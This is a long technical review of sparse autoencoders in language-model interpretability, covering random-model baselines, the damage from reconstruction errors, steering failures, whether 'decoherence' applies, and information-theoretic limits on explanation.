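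This baseline is only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 allows an atom to turn by 37 degrees, so training can give it a cosine of up to 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder could also learn when each latent should be active.

The stricter baselines did worse on several measures. SAEs with completely fixed atoms explained only 58% of the variance, and those with fixed encoder directions 60%, so both left more than two and a half times as much variance unexplained as the fully trained SAE. Both scored about 0.6 on the editing test, and only about 30% of the latents with fixed encoder directions had labels that scored above 0.7. The exception was concept detection, where the SAE with fixed atoms scored 0.70 with 225 active latents, the same as the fully trained one.

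So training does improve the dictionary, but some scores hardly reflect the improvement. Among tens of thousands of latents, one may correlate with a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not of SAEs as such.

### SAEs trained on untrained models

As another control, Heap, Lawson and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the resulting activations (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). In many settings, the automatic labels and the reconstructions scored about as well as they did for the trained models. When they instead gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the label scores fell to about chance.

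The labels can be correct even though the scores are similar. A model with random weights still receives the same vector each time a word appears, and it can pass on much of that information. A latent that responds to one word may therefore describe the activations correctly, even though the model has learned nothing. Researchers go wrong when they treat a high label score as evidence of a learned computation.

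Heap and colleagues did find that latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, latents at every layer responded to only one or a few tokens. The gap in label scores between trained and randomised models was also wider for smaller models, which fits an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that such scores could be used to distinguish trained from random one-layer models.

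Gerasimov and colleagues found a clearer difference in how often latents recur. They used the same procedure to train SAEs on GPT-2 and on a randomly initialised copy. Over a wide range of cosine thresholds, a large share of the trained model's latents were stable, but most of the random model's were not. Labels for the random model's latents could still score highly. Training therefore gives GPT-2's activations structure that separate SAEs repeatedly recover. However, absorption shows that a latent can recur in every run and still not match the feature a researcher has in mind.

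## Does the loss change what the model does, and is it "decoherence"?

What an SAE loses has no effect on the language model as long as the SAE only reads the model's activations. The loss can affect behaviour once researchers put the SAE's output back into the model, either to test the reconstruction or to steer the text by changing a latent. Testing and steering can both damage the model's output, but the SAE isn't always the cause.

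### Are an SAE's errors worse than random ones?

Moving an activation in any direction disturbs the model a little, so a drop in performance doesn't by itself show that the SAE has lost something important. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, therefore compared each reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. The comparison used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ. If the model originally gave token t the probability p(t) and now gives it q(t), then

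KL = Σ p(t) · ln(p(t)/q(t))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In every layer of GPT-2 small, the reconstruction changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did. Shrinkage didn't explain the gap. Nor did errors that build up along the text, because the gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token. Gurnee called the errors pathological and suspected that SAEs were missing important parts of what the model represents.

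But even a good SAE could show such a gap. If it lacks an atom for one feature, its error points in that feature's direction, which later layers may use. A random vector of the same length is spread thinly over every direction, including many that later layers don't use.

An SAE error can change predictions much more than a random displacement does, even if only a small part of it lies in the directions that affect them. Suppose the model's predictions depend on only 10 of the 768 directions in GPT-2's activations, and that the change in predictions is proportional to the squared length of the displacement within those 10. A random displacement has about 1.3% of its squared length there (10/768). An SAE error of the same length with 5% there would change predictions 3.8 times as much, which is within Gurnee's range. If activations vary a lot in those 10 directions, 5% would not be unusual.

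### A fairer baseline

*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) found that evenly random directions are a poor standard of comparison. GPT-2 responded much more to random directions drawn with the same mean and covariance as its real activations, so that they vary most where real activations do. The paper didn't test SAE errors.

Their directions had a flaw of their own, which Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out. Heimersheim and Mendel had moved an activation x towards another activation y. After a fraction t of the way, the result is

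(1 − t)x + ty

so the move erases part of x as well as adding part of y, and erasing x does a lot of damage. An SAE's error needn't do this. Lee and Heimersheim instead took the difference between two unrelated activations, y₁ and y₂, and moved x along that:

x + t(y₁ − y₂)

They used both real activations and random ones with matching covariance, and the two versions gave nearly the same results.

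On about 2 million tokens, Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's gap with evenly random directions. With the new directions, most of the gap disappeared. At layer 6, SAEs with different numbers of active latents changed the predictions about as much as the baseline did. In other layers, the SAE sometimes did more damage than the baseline and sometimes less, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also compared averages, which could hide a minority of tokens with unusually harmful errors. (Gurnee had found that the gap varied widely between tokens.)

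An SAE's error does more damage than a displacement that ignores how activations are arranged, but on average it doesn't do clearly more damage than a displacement of the same size along the difference between two ordinary activations. "Pathological" therefore looks like the wrong word for these errors, though they aren't harmless. If the linear representation hypothesis is right, the difference between two activations is a combination of the model's features. An error that does as much damage as such a difference may well consist of missing features, as Engels and colleagues concluded about part of the SAE error.

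### Matching the predictions instead

If the model's behaviour is what matters, one remedy is to train the SAE end-to-end. An end-to-end SAE learns to keep the model's predictions the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation, instead of keeping the reconstruction close to the activation. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* similarly recommends judging SAEs mainly by the model's behaviour with the reconstruction in place.

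Lee and Heimersheim's results show a risk in judging an SAE by behaviour alone. End-to-end SAEs had large reconstruction errors that hardly changed the model's predictions. When the researchers extended those errors, the effect stayed small up to a length of about 50, then rose sharply. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. In a longer write-up, Lee suggests that these SAEs may preserve the predictions by using parts of the space where activations don't normally lie. Such an SAE would preserve behaviour without describing the activation faithfully.

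Lee and Heimersheim also found that pushing GPT-2's activations along the atoms of end-to-end SAEs changed its predictions no more than pushing them along the atoms of ordinary SAEs. The comparison may be unfair to end-to-end SAEs, which preserve more of the model's performance with the same number of active latents.

The damage from an error can also depend on what later layers do with it. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* examined a circuit (a set of components that work together) that Gemma-2-2B uses to make a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause, as in "the keys that the man holds are". Removing the SAE errors from the residual stream destroyed the circuit's performance, but restoring a small group of SAE latents in later middle layers recovered it completely.

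So the errors contained something the model needed, and the model later turned it into features that another SAE could find. The post suggests that the errors contain half-finished versions of features that the model computes over several layers. The crosscoder meant to test this got stuck in training, so the explanation remains a guess. If it is right, an SAE at one layer can miss something essential that is easy to find a few layers later.

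### Does the model treat atoms as special?

Two newer experiments test whether the directions in an SAE's dictionary affect the model differently from other directions. They push activations along these directions rather than along SAE errors, so they don't settle the dispute over Gurnee's result.

*Finding features in transformers* (2026) compared atoms with contrastive directions. To get a contrastive direction, the researchers subtracted the average activation on thirty English prompts from the average on matching Mandarin prompts. They did the same for Python and Haskell code, and for male and female. They then rotated activations in an early layer of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B towards each direction and measured the change near the end of the model.

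Contrastive directions had an effect at much smaller rotations than SAE atoms did. The atoms usually behaved like random directions, even when the researchers chose the latents most active on the prompt. The post treats this as evidence that SAEs don't find the features models compute with. But the contrastive directions had an advantage, because each one points from one large group of real activations towards another and may combine many features.

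*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* reached a more favourable result by asking whether the model responds more to pure directions than to mixtures. Let R₁ and R₂ be the pushes needed along two directions separately to produce a fixed response, and let r₁ and r₂ be the parts of a mixed push that produces the same response. The researchers fitted the exponent p in

(r₁/R₁)^p + (r₂/R₂)^p = 1

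With p = 2, a mixture has the same effect as a pure push of the same size, and with a higher p it has to be larger to match. For the 33 most active latents of an SAE at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.28 (95% confidence interval 2.14 to 2.47). It averaged 2.03 for random directions and 2.42 for contrastive ones.

The difference is statistically clear but small. In an even mixture, r₁/R₁ and r₂/R₂ both equal 2^(−1/p), so the mixture's length in these rescaled units is

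√2 · 2^(−1/p) = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

This is 1 when p is 2 and about 1.04 when p is 2.28, so in the second case a mixture of two atoms has to be only about 4% larger than a pure push.

The two results are compatible. The contrastive comparison measured how differently the model responds to each direction, and dividing by R₁ and R₂ removes that difference. Atoms could need a large push and still have slightly more effect than their mixtures. The favourable result also covers only very active latents at one layer of one model.

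### Why pushing along an atom can break the text

Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations as it runs. With an SAE, researchers usually raise one latent's value and decode. In the method that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use, the model receives

x̂ + s · z_max · aᵢ

where aᵢ is the chosen atom, z_max is the largest latent value on the prompt, and s is the strength of the push. This drops the reconstruction error, so the activation would change even with s = 0. Bad output after steering can therefore come from the missing part, from the push, or from both. Adding the error back would separate them.

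The push itself can move the activation to a point the model never produces. On a circle of weekdays with radius one, Monday might be at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), 51 degrees away. Adding three times Tuesday's atom to Monday's activation gives (2.87, 2.35). This point is at 39 degrees, short of Tuesday's 51, and is 3.7 times as far from the centre as any weekday. Moving the activation to Tuesday's position requires removing Monday as well as adding Tuesday.

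A large push also weakens everything else in the activation. Before most computations, the model rescales the activation to a standard length. If the push is perpendicular to the activation and twice as long, the length grows by a factor of √5, and rescaling shrinks every original component to 45% of its original size, including those the model was using to keep track of grammar and topic.

A model's predictions seem less sensitive to small changes in real activations than in artificial ones. When Heimersheim and Mendel rotated a real GPT-2 activation in random directions, the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from an artificial activation with realistic mean and covariance, the predictions began to change immediately. They call the stable region around a real activation a plateau. One explanation is that the model corrects small errors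 caused by superposition, but they accept that GPT-2 may just behave oddly on activations it doesn't normally produce.

Sums of SAE atoms don't fully reproduce this stability. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE latents. These activations behaved more like real ones when they matched some statistical and geometric properties of real SAE codes, but they still had no plateaus. A plausible set of active latents is apparently not enough to make an activation that the model processes like a real one.

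Plateaus would also make it hard to choose how strongly to push an activation. *Activation plateaus* (2025) describes how the model's output changes little at first as one activation is moved toward another, then jumps in the middle. A weak push may therefore have no effect until a slight increase in its strength causes a large one.

### Choosing better latents

Steering also fails when researchers choose the wrong latent. They usually pick one by looking at the texts that activate it, but its effect on the output may not match those texts. Arad and colleagues found that few latents in Gemma-2-2B and 9B score highly for both their response to input and their effect on output.

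They give an example of each kind. One latent was active on the word "primary", and pushing strongly along its atom made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. Another latent promoted the word "hair". Pushing moderately along its atom produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair, but pushing harder made the model write "hair" over and over. Even the right kind of latent therefore helps only within a limited range of strengths.

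To find suitable latents, Arad and colleagues multiply each atom by the model's output matrix, which gives the tokens it should promote. They then push the model's activations along the atom on a neutral prompt and check whether those tokens become more likely. Dropping latents that scored low on this check raised the average number of promoted tokens in a 20-token continuation from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. They chose steering strengths that balanced this count against fluency, measured by the text's perplexity under Gemma-2-9B.

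That test is partly circular, because the filter and the outcome use the same promoted tokens. AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs had done badly, is a better check. The table shows scores for an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, and higher scores are better. LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, and prompting means asking for the concept in words.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
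| SAE, AxBench's own result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, selected latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's own SAE scores. Selection improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered latents, so much of the gain came from other differences in the set-up. The filtered scores also seem to cover only the concepts whose latents passed the filter. Even so, part of the apparent weakness of SAE steering came from poor latent selection, which is easy to fix. Prompting still scored about twice as high.

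Perplexity may not be a reliable check on fluency either. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, steered two chat models towards six personas, such as "evil" and "humorous", and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the coherence of the answers. Coherence collapsed as the steering grew stronger, and perplexity didn't predict when. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths that made the answers incoherent.

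Izawa and colleagues computed their directions as differences between average activations, without using an SAE. Incoherent text is therefore a general risk of pushing hard on the residual stream and doesn't by itself show that an SAE has lost anything. Pushing on only three attention heads produced the personas with much less damage. The researchers think this is because a push on the residual stream also amplifies unrelated features.

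### The same latent can have different effects

Even a latent that matters to the model may not have a consistent effect that could be used for steering. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) introduces Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, which measures this consistency by removing one latent from the reconstruction in many different texts and recording how the model's logits change each time.

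Removing latent i changes the reconstruction by −zᵢaᵢ, which has the same direction in every text. The later layers process this change together with everything else in the text, so its effect on the logits can point in a different direction each time. One measure of this is the average cosine between the effects in pairs of texts. A value near 1 means that removing the latent shifts the logits in nearly the same direction in every text, and a value near 0 can mean that the effects are unrelated.

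Consistent one-directional effects were rare in the ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs tested, which had about 65,000 latents each at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions. Latents involved in following a pattern in the prompt mostly had scattered effects.

The pattern-following latents were still important. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to sets of random words and the model had to give the right label. On examples the model had originally answered correctly, removing nine latents from a TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. The researchers added the reconstruction error back, so the drop came only from removing the latents.

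Not every readable latent can steer the output in one fixed direction, so scattered effects don't necessarily mean that the SAE has broken a feature into pieces. For example, a latent that helps the model copy a word should raise the logit of "enlarged" in one text and "find" in another. If removing it lowers only the copied word's logit, the cosine between the two effects is zero, even though the latent does the same job both times.

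### What could "decoherence" mean?

No published study appears to measure an effect of SAEs under the name "decoherence". The word has an exact meaning in quantum physics, and related words have other meanings in mathematics and in the study of text.

In physics, decoherence is the loss of observable phase relations between the parts of a quantum state. Suppose a particle can take two paths with equal probability, and the two parts of its state differ by a phase φ. When the paths meet again, the probability of one particular outcome is

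½(1 + r cos φ)

The number r measures how much the environment's states for the two paths overlap. If the environment is in the same state either way, r is 1 and the phase can move the probability anywhere between 0 and 1. If the environment's state reveals which path the particle took, r is 0 and the probability is always one half, so the phase no longer affects measurements on the particle alone.

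*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2026) explains why decoherence doesn't carry over to language models. An ordinary model's activations are lists of real numbers without quantum phases. The model has no division into a system and an environment, and its outputs don't follow the quantum rule for turning a state into probabilities. Superposition in a neural network doesn't imply a quantum state, despite the shared name. The paper doesn't discuss SAEs, but an SAE adds none of the missing features, since its encoder and decoder are also ordinary functions of real numbers.

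Decoherence and neural networks both involve small overlaps between vectors. In a network, these overlaps cause interference between features. According to Svozil, if k features of similar strength point in random directions in d dimensions, the typical interference is about √(k/d) of one feature's strength. With 64 features in 4,096 dimensions, this is one eighth. But a smaller overlap between environment states in physics means more decoherence, while a smaller overlap between features in a network makes each one easier to read.

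The analogy also fails for the reconstruction error. In decoherence, phase information spreads into an environment that nobody can fully track. An SAE's error is one known vector, and adding it back restores the original activation exactly.

In sparse coding, "decoherence" could mean lowering a dictionary's mutual coherence. That would usually be an improvement rather than a loss, although atoms that tile a curve have to overlap.

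People might also call explanations incoherent if separate SAEs describe the same activations differently. Researchers have measured this disagreement between training runs, but it concerns the descriptions and doesn't change what the model does. The same is true when an SAE's code changes erratically from one token to the next, which Temporal SAEs try to prevent.

The everyday sense of "decoherence", text that stops making sense, best fits a measured effect on the model. Strong steering along an SAE atom can reduce the output to one repeated word. But Izawa and colleagues produced the same kind of collapse without an SAE, so "SAE decoherence" would wrongly attribute it to the SAE. "Loss of coherence under steering" describes the effect without implying a cause, and KL divergence is already a more precise measure of the damage from inserting a reconstruction.

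## Does simplification set a hard limit on what interpretability can recover?

An explanation is useful because it is simpler than what it explains, and simplifying means leaving something out. This suggests that some loss would remain even if researchers fixed every fault of SAEs. The strongest version of the argument has three steps: processing an activation can't add information, a sparse code can hold only a limited amount, and a person can read only a short description. These steps rest on different assumptions, and some prove much less than they seem to.

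### Processing cannot add information

Let C be some property of a text, such as whether it is in French. The mutual information I(C; x) is the number of bits by which knowing the activation x reduces our uncertainty about C. An SAE computes its code z from x alone, so the data processing inequality applies:

I(C; z) ≤ I(C; x)

To prove it, split the information that x and z together give about C in two ways:

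I(C; x) + I(C; z | x) = I(C; z) + I(C; x | z)

Each term with a bar measures the information one vector adds about C when we already know the other. Once we know x, the code z adds nothing, so I(C; z | x) is zero. The term I(C; x | z) can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

The same inequality applies to a label or summary written from the code. For example, if C is whether a text is French, and half of all texts are, then C carries one bit. If the code is wrong about this for 11% of French texts and 11% of the others, it keeps only half a bit of information about C, and no analysis of the code alone can recover the rest.

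The inequality doesn't show that an SAE must lose information, because the two sides can be equal. An SAE with two atoms per axis and no limit on active latents loses nothing. Mutual information also doesn't measure how easy information is to read, which is what SAEs are meant to improve. For someone with the key, an encrypted letter contains as much information as the original, but they have to decrypt it before they can read it.

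### A sparse code has limited capacity

For example, an SAE might encode an activation with d = 4,096 dimensions using k = 64 active latents out of m = 65,536. There are about 2^728 ways to choose the 64 latents, so recording the choice takes 728 bits. Storing their values at 8 bits each takes another 512 bits, so the code holds 1,240 bits.

Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the smallest error that any code can achieve with a given number of bits. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) applies this framework to SAEs, with the number of active latents as the cost and the mean squared error as the distortion. Suppose the activation is isotropic Gaussian noise, which has the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. With R bits, the FVU of any code is then at least

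2^(−2R/d) = 2^(−2 × 1,240 / 4,096) ≈ 0.66

So about 66% of the variance is missing at best. To get the FVU down to 10%, the code would need about 6,800 bits.

Latent values are real numbers, so in principle they could hold unlimited information, but a linear decoder can't use it. Even with exact values, each reconstruction lies in one of 2^728 flat 64-dimensional regions. On average, such a region captures 64/4,096, or 1.6%, of the squared length of a random vector. The chance that it captures more than about 27% is roughly 1 in 2^728, so even the best region rarely captures more than that. An SAE of this size would therefore leave at least about 73% of the noise unexplained, no matter which atoms it uses.

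These figures are only an illustration, because real activations are far from isotropic. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and one of Bhalla and colleagues' SAEs explained 85% of their variance with half that many latents, 64 of them active. If Gaussian variance is spread evenly over 400 directions, the limit for 1,240 bits drops from 66% to 1.4%.

The limit could still matter if part of the activation resembles noise. Suppose a fifth of the variance is an isotropic Gaussian component. Even if the code used all its bits for this component, it would miss 66% of the component's variance, or 13% of the total. That is not far below the constants of 18 to 20% in the scaling laws fitted by Gao and colleagues and by Engels and colleagues. But nobody has shown that activations contain such a component, and if it were pure noise, there would be little in it to explain.

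### Packing codes into a smaller code

*SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a capacity limit for stacked SAEs that doesn't depend on how activations are distributed. In a stacked SAE, a second SAE compresses the first one's code into fewer active latents, in the hope that the second code will contain more general concepts.

Suppose the first code has 6 active latents out of 65,536, which can be chosen in more than 2^86 ways. If all six have the same value and the code has length B, any two of these codes are at least 0.58B apart. To reconstruct each one to within B/8, the second SAE must map them to clearly different codes, as long as small changes to its decoder's input don't cause huge changes in the output. But if it has 2 active latents out of 4,096, each with about 80 distinguishable values, it has only about 2^36 distinguishable codes, so it can't reconstruct them all that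 accurately.

The theorem assumes that the second SAE has to handle every combination of latents, but real text produces only a tiny share of them. It also doesn't cover a single SAE applied to activations. A more general description is supposed to drop detail, so this kind of loss isn't clearly a fault. Zhao and colleagues use the theorem to motivate a design that trains the second SAE on the first one's atoms instead of its codes.

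### A person can read only a short description

With ten-word labels, describing the 64 active latents in the earlier example takes 640 words for one token at one layer. A prompt of 1,000 tokens takes 640,000 words. Nobody will read that much, so any explanation people use has to be much shorter than the full list of active latents.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that a short explanation can't match a complex model exactly. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Suppose people can understand only programs of at most n bits. If the shortest program for the model is longer than that, no program they can understand computes the same function as the model. Since there are at most 2^(n+1) − 1 programs they can understand, one of them has the smallest error, and that error is above zero.

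This leaves open how large the error is. The best short explanation could differ from the model on one input in a billion. Rao finds that explanations of random functions must have substantial error, but a trained model isn't a random function. The result also covers only a model's outputs, and an explanation that gets every output right could still describe the wrong internal mechanism.

Kolmogorov complexity can also be low for a model that nobody understands. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules. If its training is exactly repeatable, a short program containing the rules, the training procedure and a random seed can compute the whole network. That program is far shorter than a list of the network's weights, and it is a perfect explanation by Rao's definition. But it doesn't help anyone understand why AlphaZero plays one move rather than another.

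Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, take the quality of the model into account. They prove that four things can't all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation, and complete faithfulness. Completely faithful means that a program can compute the model's output probabilities from the explanation to any desired precision. Apart from small terms, their inequality is

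(average log-perplexity) + (length of the explanation) ≥ average of C(Y | X)

The log-perplexity is low when the model gives the true answers high probability. C(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces the true answer Y from the input X.

This is because a faithful explanation can serve as part of such a program. It supplies the model's probabilities, and a standard compression method can then specify the true answer in about −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability the model gave that answer. The explanation and these bits together produce the answer, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that produces it.

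The bound can be very weak for a single question, because the shortest program for an answer is never much longer than the answer itself. For example, a model that perfectly answers a million questions with random yes-or-no answers has to store a million bits, but each answer is only one bit, so the inequality hardly restricts the explanation of any one answer. If all million questions form one input, C(Y | X) rises to about a million bits. A perfect model's log-perplexity is zero, so the explanation then has to be about a million bits long.

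Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a given use. Their theorem, like Rao's, doesn't determine how good a partial explanation can be. Suzuki and Wang assume that an explanation must be short to be understood, but a short explanation may still not be understandable, so the limit in practice could be stricter than the one their inequality sets.

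### Judging an SAE by the length of its description

If an explanation has to be short, researchers can make shortness part of the goal. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once, then a code for each token. The best SAE keeps the error below a chosen level with the fewest bits. They estimate that one code takes at most

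L0 · (B + log₂ m)

bits, where B is the number of bits per value and log₂ m is the number needed to name one latent. For the SAE with 65,536 latents, this gives 1,536 bits. The exact figure of 1,240 is lower because the order of the active latents doesn't matter.

This measure penalises extreme sparsity as well as density. An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needs 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per value. Sending the 768 entries of the activation directly takes 5,376. At the other extreme, an SAE could have one atom for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one latent would ever be active, but naming it would take about 2,000 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this case, which doesn't match their formula.)

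They acknowledge that the comparison with the raw activation is slightly unfair because this SAE explained only 93% of the variance, but this makes a large difference. By the Gaussian formula, an ideal code could describe even 768-dimensional noise to that accuracy in about 1,470 bits. The SAE's code is therefore hardly shorter than one that uses no structure in the activations, so its advantage has to be that people can interpret its parts.

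Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement called independent additivity. A person should be able to understand each latent separately, and the explanation of several latents should be the sum of their separate explanations. Without this, a reader of 65,536 latents might have to consider more than two billion pairs. But if the model uses combinations whose meaning differs from the sum of their parts, an explanation that meets this requirement will miss some of what the model does.

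They tested the approach on images of handwritten digits by comparing SAEs that had the same reconstruction error. Very sparse SAEs learned atoms that looked like whole digits, and dense ones learned small spots. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share.

Description length can also discourage absorption. In the earlier example, 5% of tokens are about elephants and 15% about other animals. If the sender encodes each latent separately, reporting which latents are active takes 1.008 bits per token without absorption and 0.896 with it. But without absorption, the "animal" latent is on for every elephant token, so the sender can skip the "elephant" latent whenever "animal" is off. This reduces the code without absorption to 0.884 bits, making it shorter than the code with absorption. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest hierarchical SAEs for this reason.

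The preference depends on which patterns the sender is allowed to use. With absorption, the two latents are never active together, and a sender who used that fact could also get down to 0.884 bits. The two versions contain the same information, so a perfect compression method would compress both to the same length. Choosing between them requires an assumption about which kinds of structure people find easy to understand.

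### Does the network use what is lost?

In the capacity argument, every bit counts equally, but a description could leave out many bits without harm if the network ignores them. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* to make this precise with renormalisation, a framework from physics for describing a system at coarser scales while tracking which details still matter. They point to low-variance directions in activation space as a sign that networks treat many directions as irrelevant. They aim to guarantee a bound on the influence of whatever a description leaves out.

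Their paper is a research agenda, so no such guarantee exists yet. Low variance is also weak evidence that a direction doesn't matter, since a direction that represents a rare warning sign may vary little overall and still decide the output when the sign appears. Restoring the nonlinear error of SAEs improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that error, which is evidence that the model uses some of what SAEs lose.

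Another reply is that networks simplify too. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how many features a layer effectively holds. They let pᵢ be latent i's share of the total latent activity in an SAE and calculate

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally active latents give F = 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, F is about 1.2. When F exceeds the number of neurons in the layer, they conclude that the features must interfere with one another and that the compression is lossy. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the loss in toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues. The bounds are tight when features are very rare.

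An explanation of an activation doesn't need to include what the network has already discarded. Networks can also make accurate predictions from lossy summaries. But interference doesn't always destroy information, because under the conditions for unique sparse codes, an activation can determine more features than it has dimensions. Bereska and colleagues' measure therefore doesn't show how much the network has lost, and it can't count features that the SAE missed. Whatever an SAE loses is in addition to what the network has lost.

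### Keeping the error or narrowing the question

Researchers can avoid losing anything by keeping the error e as a separate term, but e is a list of 4,096 unexplained numbers. At 8 bits each, they take up 32,768 bits, about 26 times as many as the sparse code. Keeping e is useful for editing latents, but it doesn't make e easier to understand.

A limit on any single description of the whole model doesn't prevent researchers from answering each particular question well, so it may be more useful to ask narrower questions. For example, whether a text is in French takes one bit to answer, and a linear probe can read that bit from the full activation, avoiding the SAE's loss. Rao similarly finds that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for a limited range of inputs.

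Researchers need to know what they are looking for to train a probe, so they can't train one for dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought of. This is part of the appeal of listing all of a model's features and checking each one, but that works only if the list is complete.

### Would a complete list of features explain the model?

Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, argues that a list of features might not completely describe a model, however long the list is. The strong feature hypothesis says that everything a network computes with is a direction, and that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both claims are true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the model. Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but considers this weak evidence that they represent everything that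 way.

A longer list of atoms can also make the explanation worse. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. Six atoms are enough to describe this, but a wider SAE may learn nine, one for each combination. The reconstruction is just as good, but the list no longer shows that colour and shape are separate.

Some directions may also make no sense in isolation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network has something similar, a researcher who looks only at the texts that activate it won't learn what it is for.

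The more general objection is that some of a model's knowledge may not be stored as variables. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A chess program might represent the board explicitly, but it also needs a way to choose moves. Its knowledge of how knights move could be spread over many small mechanisms, with no direction that represents the rule. Smith also points out that "the model recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature" is an incomplete explanation, because it leaves out how the feature works.

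In a later comment, Smith wrote that the essay should have been more confident and that SAEs are more useful for exploration than for finding the model's true variables. Neither the essay nor the comment measures how much of a model's knowledge is tacit. The objection also applies to probes and to text descriptions of activations, which all look for information at one point in the network. It applies less to methods that trace how the network's components work together.

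### A representation that directions miss

Recurrent networks are a counterexample to the claim that networks represent everything as directions. Csordás and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained networks to memorise a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The networks read one token at a time into a vector of fixed size. Some recorded each token's position in the size of the token's contribution to this vector rather than in the contribution's direction. The researchers call this an onion representation because the tokens lie in layers of different sizes.

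In a simplified version, token A adds to the vector along (1, 0) and token B along (0, 1), and each token's contribution is a tenth as large as the previous one's. Two sequences then give

A, B, B: (1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0, 0.01) = (1, 0.11)

A, B, A: (1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

An SAE with one atom per token reconstructs both vectors exactly, with the same two latents active for each. The order of the tokens is stored in the decimal places of the latent values. An error of 0.01% of the squared length would be enough to erase the third token.

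Yet the sequence is easy to read once you know the method, which is to take the larger entry, subtract its token, multiply what is left by ten, and repeat. For (1, 0.11), this gives A, then B, then B. The onion is therefore a problem for descriptions built from directions, but not a general limit on explanation.

It isn't clear how often language models do anything like this. Csordás and colleagues found only the onion solution in their smallest networks, whose vectors had 48 or 64 entries. Networks with 128 or more learned a separate linear subspace for each position, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts, although the researchers found that these larger networks were also compatible with onion-based mechanisms. Large language models have thousands of dimensions, but they also have far more to store.

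### Do text descriptions face the same limit?

The capacity argument also applies to text. A passage of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold at most about 1,060 bits, fewer than the 1,240 in the sparse code, and ordinary prose holds far less. Text can still be a better explanation, because it can describe relationships and draw on what the reader already knows. But neither a natural language autoencoder using a short passage nor an SAE using a few latents can describe isotropic noise accurately.

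Activation inversion tests what text can recover from a single direction. A language model writes a passage that makes another model produce the direction. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to do this. They gave the copy a direction v, ran its passage through the original model, and rewarded it according to the highest cosine similarity between v and any of the resulting activations. Anyone can check a passage by running the original model on it, without the judge needed to evaluate a description of the direction.

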